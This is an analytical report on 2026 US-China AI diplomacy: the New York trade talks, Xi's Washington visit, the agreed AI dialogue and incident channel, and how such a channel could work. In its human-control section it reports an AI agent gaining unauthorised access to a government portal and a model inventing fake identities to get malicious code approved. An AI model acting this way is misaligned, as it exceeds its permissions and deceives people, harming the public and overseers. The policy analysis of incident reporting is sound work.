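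The American ideas of early September had relied on laboratories, but the proposal in New York was for governments to notify each other. This is closer to what Chinese scholars such as Cai Cuihong and Sun Chenghao had in mind. It also spares American companies from confiding directly in competitors whom US agencies had accused of theft twelve days earlier. The governments might still depend on laboratories to tell them about incidents, and Bessent is not reported to have said how that would work.

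He did not claim that China had accepted the American proposal. According to Caixin, it would go to the summit for the two presidents to consider. By the end of 20 September, Chinese officials had heard the proposal but had not responded publicly.

Fortune's headline, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026), presented an American proposal as a joint one, although the article's first sentence attributes it to the US alone. Reuters correctly attributed the proposal in its headline, *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (Lawder and Slodkowski, 2026). George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, was also premature in telling the Associated Press that the mechanism was the "initial outcome" of the talks and a precedent that other countries might follow. He had better grounds for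 calling the two sides' agreement to keep talking significant.

### Export controls

Greer told reporters that US export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda of the AI talks. Beijing had wanted to reopen the issue, so its exclusion was a gain for the American side. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended excluding it.

In Caixin's account, however, Greer's remark was only about the AI part of the day. The same people spent the rest of the day on trade, and China could have raised the controls then without breaking any rule about the AI agenda. Nobody reported that it did. China's Ministry of Commerce did not mention the controls when it listed the topics four days later, but its list ended with "other" issues of common concern, which could have included them.

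Leaving the controls out also meant the US had no concession on chips to offer, so it had to persuade China that a notification mechanism was worth having for its own sake. That may be another reason the proposal was so modest.

### What Beijing made public

Li Chenggang spoke first for the Chinese side. He called the talks "not bad", according to Stanciuc. He also said the two countries had discussed trade and investment and had opened a dialogue on AI, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported in *川習會前會! 紐約中美經貿談判 李成鋼 : 都談了 還就人工智能領域對話* (Li Zhiliang, 2026).

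The official readout came on Monday morning, Beijing time, and runs to two sentences in Xinhua's *中美经贸磋商在美国纽约举行* (2026). It names He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer, describes "economic and trade consultations", and lists the implementation of earlier agreements and the promotion of trade and investment. The last clause says the two sides also "held a dialogue" on AI-related issues. *Cuoshang*, the word used for the trade talks, suggests bargaining towards an agreement, while *duihua*, the word used for AI, means only a conversation. The readout does not mention the American proposal.

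Headlines reveal little about the balance between AI and trade at the meeting. Shortly after ten on Monday morning, the state newspaper China Daily published Xinhua's summary as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). About two hours later, it published the same official account as *China, US delegations hold trade talks in New York* (China Daily, 2026).

At a press conference on 24 September, hours before Trump received Xi, Ministry of Commerce spokesperson He Yadong said that the meeting had been the eighth round of economic and trade consultations and had produced "several" points of consensus. The topics included reciprocal tariff cuts, the boards for trade and investment, and the extension of a joint arrangement from an earlier round in Kuala Lumpur. The spokesperson said separately that He Lifeng and Bessent, the leads for China and the United States,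 had held a "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. China National Radio reported the remarks in *商务部：中美第八轮经贸磋商达成多项共识 双方就人工智能进行首次对话* (Jiao and Wang, 2026).

That sentence settled one question left over from the summer, since Beijing now had a named counterpart for Bessent on AI. It contained no claim of consensus. By "first", the spokesperson meant the first AI dialogue within the trade mechanism. The radio's headline leaves out the mechanism, so someone who read only the headline could conclude that the two governments had never talked about AI before, although they had done so in Geneva.

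China's silence on the proposal has at least two plausible explanations. A vice premier would not normally accept in public something his president was about to discuss, and the US itself was referring the idea to the summit. Beijing may also have preferred not to endorse a mechanism that Washington had just publicly presented as its own. Lü Ningsi, a commentator on Phoenix, saw the contrast as typical of the two countries. In his view, the Americans wanted specific results to advertise at home before the midterm elections, while the Chinese held to principles and avoided fixing details too early. Something similar had happened in May, when Bessent talked about a protocol and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only a dialogue.

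There is little sign that Beijing disliked the idea. Caixin put the American proposal in its headline, and Lü welcomed "hotline-style" notification as a way to reduce misjudgement. Neither speaks for the government, but China Daily stays close to official views. On Tuesday it reported that the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, had asked the week before for formal channels to discuss AI safety and manage significant AI incidents. *Beijing, Washington hold candid exchanges during talks on economic and trade issues* (China Daily, 2026) did not mention that Bessent had just proposed something similar.

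### What the two sides agreed

The firmest result was on trade. Bessent and Greer said both countries had agreed to start up the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi had discussed in Beijing in May. "Today those notions have become reality," Greer said. The board's job is to look for tariff cuts on goods that neither government considers sensitive.

Other sources describe the board more cautiously. Lawder and Slodkowski report that the meeting covered "plans" to make it operational, and the Chinese spokesperson said that the two sides discussed establishing it. The two governments had not settled which goods would qualify. Greer said that the list might include consumer and farm goods, energy products and medical devices, but disclosed no tariff rates. Phoenix puts the value of the goods under discussion at about $30 billion. The safest reading is that the two sides agreed on 20 September to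 start the board but had yet to negotiate its first tariff cuts.

The two sides agreed to keep talking about AI. Stanciuc reports that they would meet again on the subject, without a date, place or format. In the earliest Reuters dispatch, published by The Korea Times as *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026), Bessent says only that the two sides had agreed to meet again, which could have meant another trade round. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) makes a further AI meeting the more likely reading. It quotes Bessent calling the day a "very successful engagement" and reports that officials discussed setting up a formal AI dialogue. Li's remark that the two countries had opened a dialogue also supports this reading.

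A formal dialogue was under discussion and a notification mechanism had been proposed, but neither was yet a bilateral commitment. Several subjects that one side or the other had wanted to raise are absent from the public accounts, including the copying of American models, safeguards for open-weight models and the control of Mythos and its successors. The officials may well have discussed some of them, since the talks lasted eight hours and Bessent had said four days earlier that they would cover both open-weight and closed-weight models. But neither government reported any progress on these subjects.

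### How the meeting compared with the July plan

Chen's sources in July were right about most of the practical details of the meeting, but less accurate about what kind of meeting it would be.

| Point | Reported in July | On 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September, probably before Xi's visit | Four days before Trump received Xi |
| American lead | Bessent | Bessent, with Greer |
| Chinese lead | Undecided; a rumour named Cai Qi | He Lifeng, with Li Chenggang |
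| Place | Undecided | JPMorgan's headquarters in New York |
| Subject | AI | Trade, critical minerals and AI |
| Technical content | China wanted technical discussions | No AI or technology official named |
| Definition of a frontier model | Triolo expected the two sides to try for one | No public mention |
| Mythos and later frontier models | Analysts expected China to raise them | No public mention |
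| Notification of incidents | Not among the reported topics | Proposed by the US |

The planned AI talks became one part of a trade round, which may explain the mixed signals from Washington in early September. Officials may have already expected to fold AI into the trade negotiations, in which case there was no separate AI meeting to confirm, or they may not have fixed a date.

Triolo had expected the two sides to begin with definitions, but Bessent began with a mechanism for warning each other about incidents. This was a sensible choice for a single day of talks before a summit, because two presidents can approve the principle of such warnings in an afternoon, while experts could spend months defining a "frontier model". Officials will eventually have to define which incidents require a warning.

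### A trade round with AI on the agenda

The New York talks could fairly be called an AI safety meeting. The person who described the plans to Reuters on the Saturday put "AI security" first, ahead of trade. *China, US had 'frank, constructive' talks in New York* (Reuters, 2026) also listed AI ahead of tariffs and critical minerals among the hoped-for agreements. The only new idea announced was about AI. China's Ministry of Commerce treated the AI dialogue as distinct, with its own leads, although it was part of the trade mechanism.

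Stronger evidence suggests that the meeting was mainly about trade. The Chinese government counted it as the eighth round in a series of trade negotiations. All four known participants were finance or trade officials. Al Jazeera put the approaching end of the tariff truce at the top of the agenda. Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state, told AFP that one could hope for the coming summit to produce a truce lasting through the rest of the year. The only thing the two sides agreed to start was a body for cutting tariffs.

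The order in which a source lists the topics is weak evidence of the meeting's main purpose, since other sources put trade first, as did Bessent after the meeting. The makeup of the delegations is better evidence. A government that mainly wanted to discuss AI safety would have sent at least one person responsible for it, and would have had little reason to hide that person. The New York talks were an economic meeting that included a conversation about AI, however long, and only that conversation can fairly be called "AI safety talks".

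The label matters because the trade mechanism was also going to handle the follow-up. The Chinese spokesperson said on 24 September that the two sides would stay in close contact on that work within the mechanism. One advantage of this arrangement was that the trade teams had met eight times and knew each other, while the separate AI dialogue begun in Geneva never reached a second round. But it also tied AI to the most contentious part of the relationship. If the truce broke down in November, the officials responsible for continuing an AI dialogue would also be fighting over tariffs.

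## Xi's visit to Washington, 23 to 25 September 2026: what the leaders agreed on AI

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from Wednesday 23 to Friday 25 September 2026, his first trip to the city in more than a decade. Two AI matters were still unresolved between the presidents. They had agreed in May to hold a dialogue, but it still had no name, purpose or timetable. On the Sunday before the visit, Bessent had proposed that the two governments warn each other of serious AI incidents.

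### Xi's appeal for human control

Xi raised AI twice on Thursday 24 September, first in public at the White House welcoming ceremony. According to InfoQuest, a Thai news agency that relayed Xinhua's coverage, he said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop and manage AI for the good of humanity, and had to keep it under human control at all times. Trump spoke of his "truly great friendship" with Xi, The New Indian Express reported in *Trump hails 'great friendship'* (2026).

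Xi discussed AI a second time in the talks that followed, according to the official Chinese summary in Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). He described the two countries as competitors in AI with "even more reasons to cooperate", and wanted them to use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other". He said they could continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and work together against misuse and abuse. He also repeated the point about human control. Xinhua published a separate story on these remarks alone, and the state news site Guangming Online carried it, so the Chinese government evidently wanted people to notice them.

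The line about guarding against each other was probably a complaint about export controls, and perhaps about Mythos, which Anthropic had not shared with any Chinese organisation. Xi named neither in the published summary. In July, Chinese authorities had been considering their own limits on foreign access to China's most powerful models, which weakens the complaint.

"Human control" is harder to interpret. When Biden and Xi used the phrase in Lima in 2024, they applied it only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it was fairly clear what would violate it. In Washington, Xi applied it to AI as a whole and did not indicate how strictly he meant it. Companies already sold agents that worked for hours without a person approving each step. A strict reading of Xi's principle would rule those agents out, while a loose one would permit almost any agent that somebody could in theory switch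 off.

Xi's appeal for human control still had some substance, because AI systems had recently escaped control in an ordinary sense. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on the summit's AI results, mentions both cases. They resemble the attack on Hugging Face that had pushed AI-directed cyberattacks up the American agenda. Xi and the American officials had much the same worry, although only Xi described it as a matter of human control.

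Trump did not share the worry, at least in public. According to the same report, he had called fears of an existential threat from AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. On the day of the talks, the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. The two presidents differed in tone, but Xi did not propose any curbs either in the remarks that China published. Ten days earlier, his foreign ministry had criticised the American call for a slowdown as "fear-mongering". Neither president asked the AI laboratories to slow down or offered to restrict those in his own country.

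### Friday 25 September: a visit without an AI result

By Friday morning, Washington time, Trump had posted about the talks on Truth Social, his social network. He called the meeting very productive, but the only discussion of AI he reported was about its name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" replacing the "poorly and inaccurately named Artificial Intelligence" with "SUPER INTELLIGENCE", according to webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026). "Everyone last night agreed, also," he added, presumably meaning the guests at Thursday's state dinner.

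The two men had tea at the White House later on Friday before visiting the archives. Trump told reporters there that they had "made great strides", according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). When Xi's visit ended, the public still knew only what Xi wanted from the AI talks and what Trump wanted to call the technology. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), published that morning, could draw only on the Chinese readout of Xi's remarks. The May summit had ended similarly, and the White House had then left AI out of its fact sheet.

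This time the White House included AI, announcing both a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), published at 11.29 on Friday night. Beijing did not comment at first, but almost six hours later, at 5.24 on Saturday morning in Washington, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both results in a few urgent lines. Xinhua published the full Chinese list at 9.51, as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Cooperation against drugs was sixth on the list, AI was seventh, and two giant pandas for the zoo in Atlanta were eighth.

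The delay may mean very little, since Xi was travelling home that day and Chinese officials may have wanted to wait until he was back. But the two governments did not publish together, as they might have done with a joint statement.

### The AI passages clause by clause

Each government announced the dialogue and the channel in three sentences. The table shows them in parts, with the Chinese side in Xinhua's English.

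| Clause | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of the dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "will occur by November 2026" | "will occur in November 2026" |
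| Incident channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments' readouts match much more closely than in earlier rounds. After Geneva in 2024, they had almost nothing in common except polite language. After the Beijing summit in May, the governments published no common description of the planned AI talks, and their wider accounts also differed. Liu compared the May readouts for the Council on Foreign Relations in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that both sides claimed stability but "did not mean the same thing". In September, they used the same sentence even to describe the relationship as a whole, which they said they would build "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

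The simplest explanation for the similar wording is that officials had agreed on it in advance, possibly in New York. The phrase "risks and benefits" was already in the Chinese readout of Thursday's talks, more than a day before the White House published anything. Some of the similarity could also come from translation, because Xinhua published its English list ten hours after the fact sheet, and a translator with the American text at hand would borrow its phrases.

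The stated purpose, to "exchange views", is modest because it obliges nobody to reach a conclusion. Neither text contains anything like the protocol against non-state actors that Bessent had described in May. China probably wanted the mention of benefits as well as risks. Before the New York talks, Bessent had spoken of "avoiding shared risks", while China's foreign ministry had wanted since May to discuss promoting AI as well as governing it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Americans could easily accept mentioning benefits, since Trump often talked about them himself.

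Xi's own points are also missing from both texts. Neither mentions human control or commits the two countries to preventing misuse together. Foreign minister Wang Yi nevertheless presented joint prevention as settled. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports him as saying that the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue mechanisms and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Trump may have agreed to this in conversation, but even the Chinese list of outcomes leaves it out, so the safer conclusion is that Xi proposed it and the two sides did not write it down.

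A likely reason for the omission is that "control" sounded to the administration like regulation. Within three days of the summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote on X that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Kratsios was describing international bodies, while Xi had been talking about people keeping control of machines. But China had wanted the United Nations to lead on AI since at least the Geneva talks, so American officials had some reason to be wary of general principles that Beijing could later cite at the UN.

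The two dates are compatible but not identical. "In November", the Chinese wording, means some day that month. "By November", the American wording, can loosely mean the same thing, but it also allows October, and read strictly it means before November begins. The Treasury had said in early September that the two sides "may meet in October", so the American wording may have kept that option open. A meeting on 10 November, for example, would satisfy the Chinese text exactly and the American text closely enough to avoid complaints.

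The White House described the AI Dialogue as already established, while the Chinese text says the two sides agreed to establish it. This makes no practical difference, and both governments described the incident channel as still to be set up.

### "Super intelligence" and AI

The White House said the two countries had also agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI. The Chinese list does not include this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Wang Yi also used the term "AI" the next day, as did the Chinese Ministry of Commerce the following Monday.

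Trump had introduced the term shortly before the summit and used it in his speech to the United Nations that month. He disliked the word "artificial" because it made intelligence sound "fake", and said that all US documents would use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). As evidence that Xi had agreed to the change, Trump said that Xi "seemed to like" it. Xi may only have been polite, and Chinese officials continued as if he had not agreed. The public record shows at most that Xi did not object.

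The new name could confuse readers. The White House's usage covers the chatbots and agents then in use, but researchers already used "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, which did not yet exist. Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher who had publicly resigned from Anthropic that month, used the word in this narrower sense when accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

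Despite its name, the Super Intelligence Dialogue can discuss AI in general, including bank fraud as well as superhuman AI. The Chinese name, AI Dialogue, is more accurate. The White House presented SI simply as a replacement for the term AI, and nothing in the fact sheet supports restricting "SI incidents" to those involving exceptionally powerful systems, which would exclude serious damage caused by an ordinary model.

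### Whether New York was the first exchange

Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one, but neither identified it. The best candidate is Bessent and He Lifeng's conversation in New York on 20 September. Several things support this inference.

On 24 September China's Ministry of Commerce called the New York conversation a "first dialogue on AI" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026; China Daily, *Consensus reached on key issues*, 2026). Later that day Xi said that the two sides could "continue" their dialogue. On 28 September the ministry published ten results of the latest trade talks, including "an arrangement for the artificial intelligence (AI) dialogue" (Li, *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*, 2026). Chinese officials, at least, clearly treated the AI Dialogue as having grown out of the New York talks.

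However, a dialogue that the presidents founded on 24 or 25 September cannot strictly have held its first session on 20 September. "Next" could also refer back to the presidents' own discussion of AI at the White House. That reading would fit a Yonhap report in The Korea Times, which said the November date appeared to refer to the next Trump–Xi meeting, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. If a conversation between the presidents would count as the next exchange, their conversation in Washington could count as the previous one. The 2024 Geneva talks are a much weaker candidate, because they took place under another US president and both governments described the AI Dialogue as newly established.

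Officials on both sides probably counted New York, informally, as the first exchange when they wrote "next". The first Chinese announcement also fits this reading, because it called the November meeting the next "round", the word the Commerce Ministry used for its series of trade consultations.

If this is right, the AI Dialogue's first session was part of a trade meeting. The summit texts don't specify a ministry, lead or participants for the next session, so the trade teams could have continued to run the dialogue or given it to someone else.

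### From the proposed mechanism to the agreed channel

The incident channel can be traced to New York with more confidence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent had focused on creating it in his meetings with Chinese officials. Caixin had reported on the Sunday that the idea would go to the presidents, and five days later it was a joint result.

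The most important change was that China publicly supported a channel for AI incidents. Chinese officials had said nothing in public about the American proposal, but by 26 September Beijing had included such a channel in its own list of the summit's achievements. Chinese scholars had been calling for something similar since May, so it was probably not a difficult concession.

The summit texts commit the two governments to less than Bessent had proposed. His proposal at least outlined a duty to notify the other government of AI incidents that affected national security. The governments instead agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, without promising to use it. The channel is broader on paper than the proposed mechanism because it covers incidents of any kind. However, the texts leave its terms, including what counts as an incident, to later negotiation.

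The summit document did not name national security as the threshold. Doing so would have taken only a few words, so officials had probably not agreed on it yet. The document also had to cover Iran, coal and tariffs, and its short passage on AI could not contain a procedure for reporting incidents. Bessent had not presented the proposal as a treaty and may never have intended a firm duty to notify.

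The AI Dialogue dates back to the May agreement, and officials discussed how to make it formal in New York. The summit added a name, a stated purpose and a month for the next meeting. The White House fact sheet from the summit was the first to mention the dialogue.

The summit texts omit several American concerns from early September: the copying of American models, safeguards for open-weight models and cooperation between laboratories. They also omit China's wish to reopen the question of chip export controls. The two governments seem to have included only points that neither had a reason to refuse.

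### What the texts commit the governments to

Neither text is legally binding. A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be binding under international law, and they normally show this intent by signing a common document. Here there was no common document. The White House issued a fact sheet, a form of press release, and China issued a list of what it called "deliverables and understandings". Either government could drop the AI Dialogue or never set up the channel without breaking any law, and the other could not take the matter to a court or an arbitrator.

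Such texts can still influence what governments do. Officials in both capitals can now point to their president's approval when they ask other agencies for staff or information. This is especially valuable in China, where few officials would want to open a channel to Washington about security incidents on their own initiative. A government that abandoned the plan would also have to explain why, after announcing it as an achievement. The Lima statement of 2024 had about the same weight.

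The Chinese list contains two stronger commitments than the one on AI. On trade, the presidents endorsed what their teams had negotiated and gave "instructions that they be implemented". On military matters, the armed forces promised an early memorandum on how to prevent crises and stay in touch during them. A memorandum is often not legally binding either, but it records who contacts whom and when. The AI item contains no instruction to implement and no promise of a written procedure. The instruction on trade could be read as covering the AI Dialogue too, because the Commerce Ministry counted the dialogue among the results of the trade talks. It would be harder to read it as covering the incident channel.

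### The other results

Most of the other results concerned trade. The two sides agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, through a Board of Trade that the White House said had begun operating that week. They extended the trade truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027, and China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the following two years. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the armed forces were to speed up work on crisis communications. The truce extension also helped the AI Dialogue, because the tariff deadline no longer fell in the same month as its November meeting.

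### Main result or no breakthrough

The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported that some analysts thought the AI channel was the summit's most consequential result and would matter more in the long run than the extended truce. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, by contrast, described the summit as "short on breakthroughs" and the visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". CBS News also saw no major breakthrough, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

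These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the summit produced few new results. The truce was extended by only two months, Trump and Xi had already agreed on the Board of Trade in May, and the military memorandum did not exist yet. The incident channel was one of the few items not already in an earlier agreement between the two countries, so it could be the summit's most important result without being a breakthrough.

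On 25 September the governments agreed on little more than the wish to have a channel for explaining AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. If an AI agent built in one country attacked a bank or a power grid in the other, a reliable way to explain what had happened and avoid a misunderstanding would be worth far more than tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. This is a stronger argument for having a channel than for celebrating the agreement, because the benefit comes only if the channel works.

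Before the summit, the Asia Society, an American organisation that studies Asia, argued in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* that a dialogue endorsed by leaders also needs agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps. Without them, the endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". The summit fits this description quite well, because Trump and Xi endorsed a channel but neither government named an agency to run it.

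Berkowitz also saw political significance in the agreement. Trump had said that what mattered in AI was beating China, and the pact acknowledged that China was serious competition. This is true, but American officials had been saying so for months. More notably, Trump approved talks about the risks of AI less than two weeks after calling AI executives' appeals for regulation a "hoax". He did not change his view of regulation, and did not have to, because the AI Dialogue regulates nothing. He could exchange views with Beijing and still try to win the race and avoid new rules. This probably made the agreement possible, and it also limited what the agreement could contain.

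The November date is the best reason to rate the result above earlier promises. In August 2024 Sullivan and Wang Yi agreed to arrange a second round of the Geneva talks, but the round never took place. This time both governments publicly named a month, only about five weeks away.

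## How an AI incident channel could work, and what the announcement leaves out

The US and China agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents, but the published plan is one sentence long, and neither government added rules for using it. Researchers had already worked out much of what such rules need to cover, drawing on nuclear hotlines, public health and bank regulation. They mostly agree on which questions the rules should answer, but not on how much anyone can demand of two governments that distrust each other.

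### What counts as an incident, and how serious it must be

"AI incident" can mean anything from a chatbot's bad medical advice to an agent that shuts down a power grid. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after the May summit, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the think tank IAPS propose reserving the channel for emergencies. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines. The channel also would not handle attacks that one government clearly attributes to the other.

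This definition is workable, but it might exclude some of the cases that put the subject on the agenda. The Anthropic model that invented identities to get malicious code approved probably did not call for a large-scale response, yet either government would want to hear about such behaviour in the other country. The September texts refer only to "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", and do not exclude military systems or deliberate attacks. Bessent later gave some idea of the intended scope when he said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors who use AI for cyber or biological threats (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

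The channel also needs a threshold for which incidents to report, and existing models differ widely. SB 53, a California law on frontier models, uses thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). An undated policy memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, would have governments report far smaller events, such as death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour. The first financial threshold is 5,000 times the second. With a $200,000 threshold, a single successful fraud could trigger a notice between the two governments, and officials would soon stop reading the notices. With a $1 billion threshold, the other government would often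 already know about an incident before it was reported.

The European Union's rules for computer failures at financial firms fall in between. They combine several measures, such as whether a failure affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or reaches two member states. Gomez and colleagues prefer this approach because a firm can measure these things during the failure.

But a threshold based on harm comes too late for some AI incidents. A developer may discover that someone has stolen a model's weights, or that a model has helped a user towards a biological weapon, long before anyone is hurt. The harm happens elsewhere, so the developer will probably never see it. Gomez and colleagues point to the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. They propose three similar triggers for AI: help with chemical, biological,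 radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model.

They tried their framework on ten cases. Under it, a state's AI-assisted espionage campaign qualified for immediate escalation, a case of strategic misalignment in an autonomous agent qualified only for an alert, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin was screened out. The framework therefore worked best on the sort of case that Elmgren and Koh would keep off a US–China channel because a state was behind it.

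A duty to report stolen model weights would fall more heavily on the United States than on China. Chinese developers release many of their leading models with open weights, so nobody needs to steal them. The imbalance would last at least until those developers keep more of their best models closed.

The September texts set no threshold. Bessent's proposal in New York had one, national security, but the agreed wording left it out. Even a vague threshold is better than none, because officials at least know which question to ask.

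### Who calls whom

The channel would need staff on duty at both ends. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department for the US, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests frontier models under agreements with the main American laboratories. The State Department has experience with this kind of work because it already hosts the American end of a nuclear notification centre. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The foreign ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart but lacks technical expertise, so they also consider putting the regulator in charge.

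They want civilian agencies because military contacts tend to suffer first when relations worsen. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a larger structure, with a coordinating group and subgroups for technical officials, industry and cyber security, including military cyber security. They would also adapt existing defence channels for AI incidents in the physical world. This would cover more kinds of incident, but more agencies would have to agree before a message goes out.

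Neither government has a single agency that is an obvious choice to run the channel. The Asia Society found in June that both lacked an institution with both the capacity to evaluate models and authority over national security. The September texts don't specify an agency. The job might fall by default to the people around Bessent and He Lifeng, who know each other but usually work on trade.

Governments also depend on others to report incidents, because the developer or the victim usually notices first. Developers miss some incidents too. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, mention state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems and were discovered only through intelligence work and journalism. Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, but they would start on the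 channel anyway because AI is advancing quickly and the negotiations will take time.

### What a notice contains, and how fast it must arrive

The bilateral memo lists what a notice should contain: a model card (a short description of the model), the nature of the failure, whether it is contained, its effects, and the follow-up measures. Containment is probably the most urgent item, since the other government needs to know whether to expect trouble. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to factual, technical information and keep out intelligence and questions of blame. They also want a shared template, which the two sides could base on existing work such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents.

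The memo gives governments 48 hours to report, which is enough time to find out what went wrong but could be far too long to prevent a misunderstanding. Elmgren and Koh criticise the existing US–China defence line for needing 48 hours' notice to set up a call. An immediate brief alert, followed by a full report within two days, would meet both needs. The September texts don't specify what a notice should contain or when it would be due.

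### Whether anyone has to answer, and how to check what they tell

Most proposals would keep the channel voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, distinguishes information sharing, which is done by mutual agreement, from incident reporting, which is usually legally required. Elmgren and Koh chose the word "notification" to avoid suggesting regulation. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise want the wider AI talks to remain a modest exchange of good practice, unlike an arms-control deal.

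But a government could accept a duty to answer notices without promising to send any. That duty could be as small as confirming that an official has received the message and will reply by a certain hour, which would reveal no secrets. The US and China could also require notice of a few extreme events and leave the rest to judgement. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, discusses mandatory thresholds alongside voluntary channels. In September the two governments did not agree to any duty to notify or to answer. On 3 October, Brown still described the notification process as something Bessent planned to propose.

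Checking a notice is harder, and the September texts provide no means of verification. The memo would have developers from both countries review reports together, which is difficult to imagine during the dispute over distillation. Godek and Elmgren propose that the governments consult each other after an incident. This could work for a closed-weight model, whose developer may have records of what users asked it to do. With an open-weight model, the only records may be on the attacker's own machines.

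### The "red telephone"

Axios reported on 22 September that people were comparing the proposed channel to a Cold War "red telephone", and Berkowitz repeated the comparison after the summit. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) describes the original hotline as a pair of teletype terminals, which printed typed messages, connected by a telegraph wire and a radio circuit. The wire ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

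The US and the Soviet Union set up the link after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when diplomatic messages travelled dangerously slowly. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) cites the Soviet ambassador's recollection that his embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a messenger and hoped he would not stop to chat on the way.

Two later agreements between the same countries, one from 1971 on accidents and one from 1988 on missile launches, are more relevant to AI incidents. The table compares their terms with the September 2026 announcement.

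| Agreement | What a government must communicate | When | Through whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing specific; the link is for emergencies | No deadline for sending; prompt delivery to the head of government | Agencies that each side designates |
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | Unexplained incidents with a possible nuclear detonation; unidentified objects on warning systems, or interference with those systems, if these could lead to nuclear war; missile launches beyond its own territory towards the other country | Immediately; launches in advance | The hotline, for urgent messages |
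| Missile launches, 1988 | Date, launch area and impact area of every launch of a land-based intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours in advance | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | No agency named |

The 2026 announcement most resembles the 1963 agreement, which set up a communications link without prescribing any messages, but the 1963 text was much more complete. The annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963, FAS copy) covers encryption, spare parts, who pays and what happens if the wire breaks. Washington sent its messages in English and Moscow in Russian, so neither leader depended on the sender's translators. Each government also had to keep the link working continuously.

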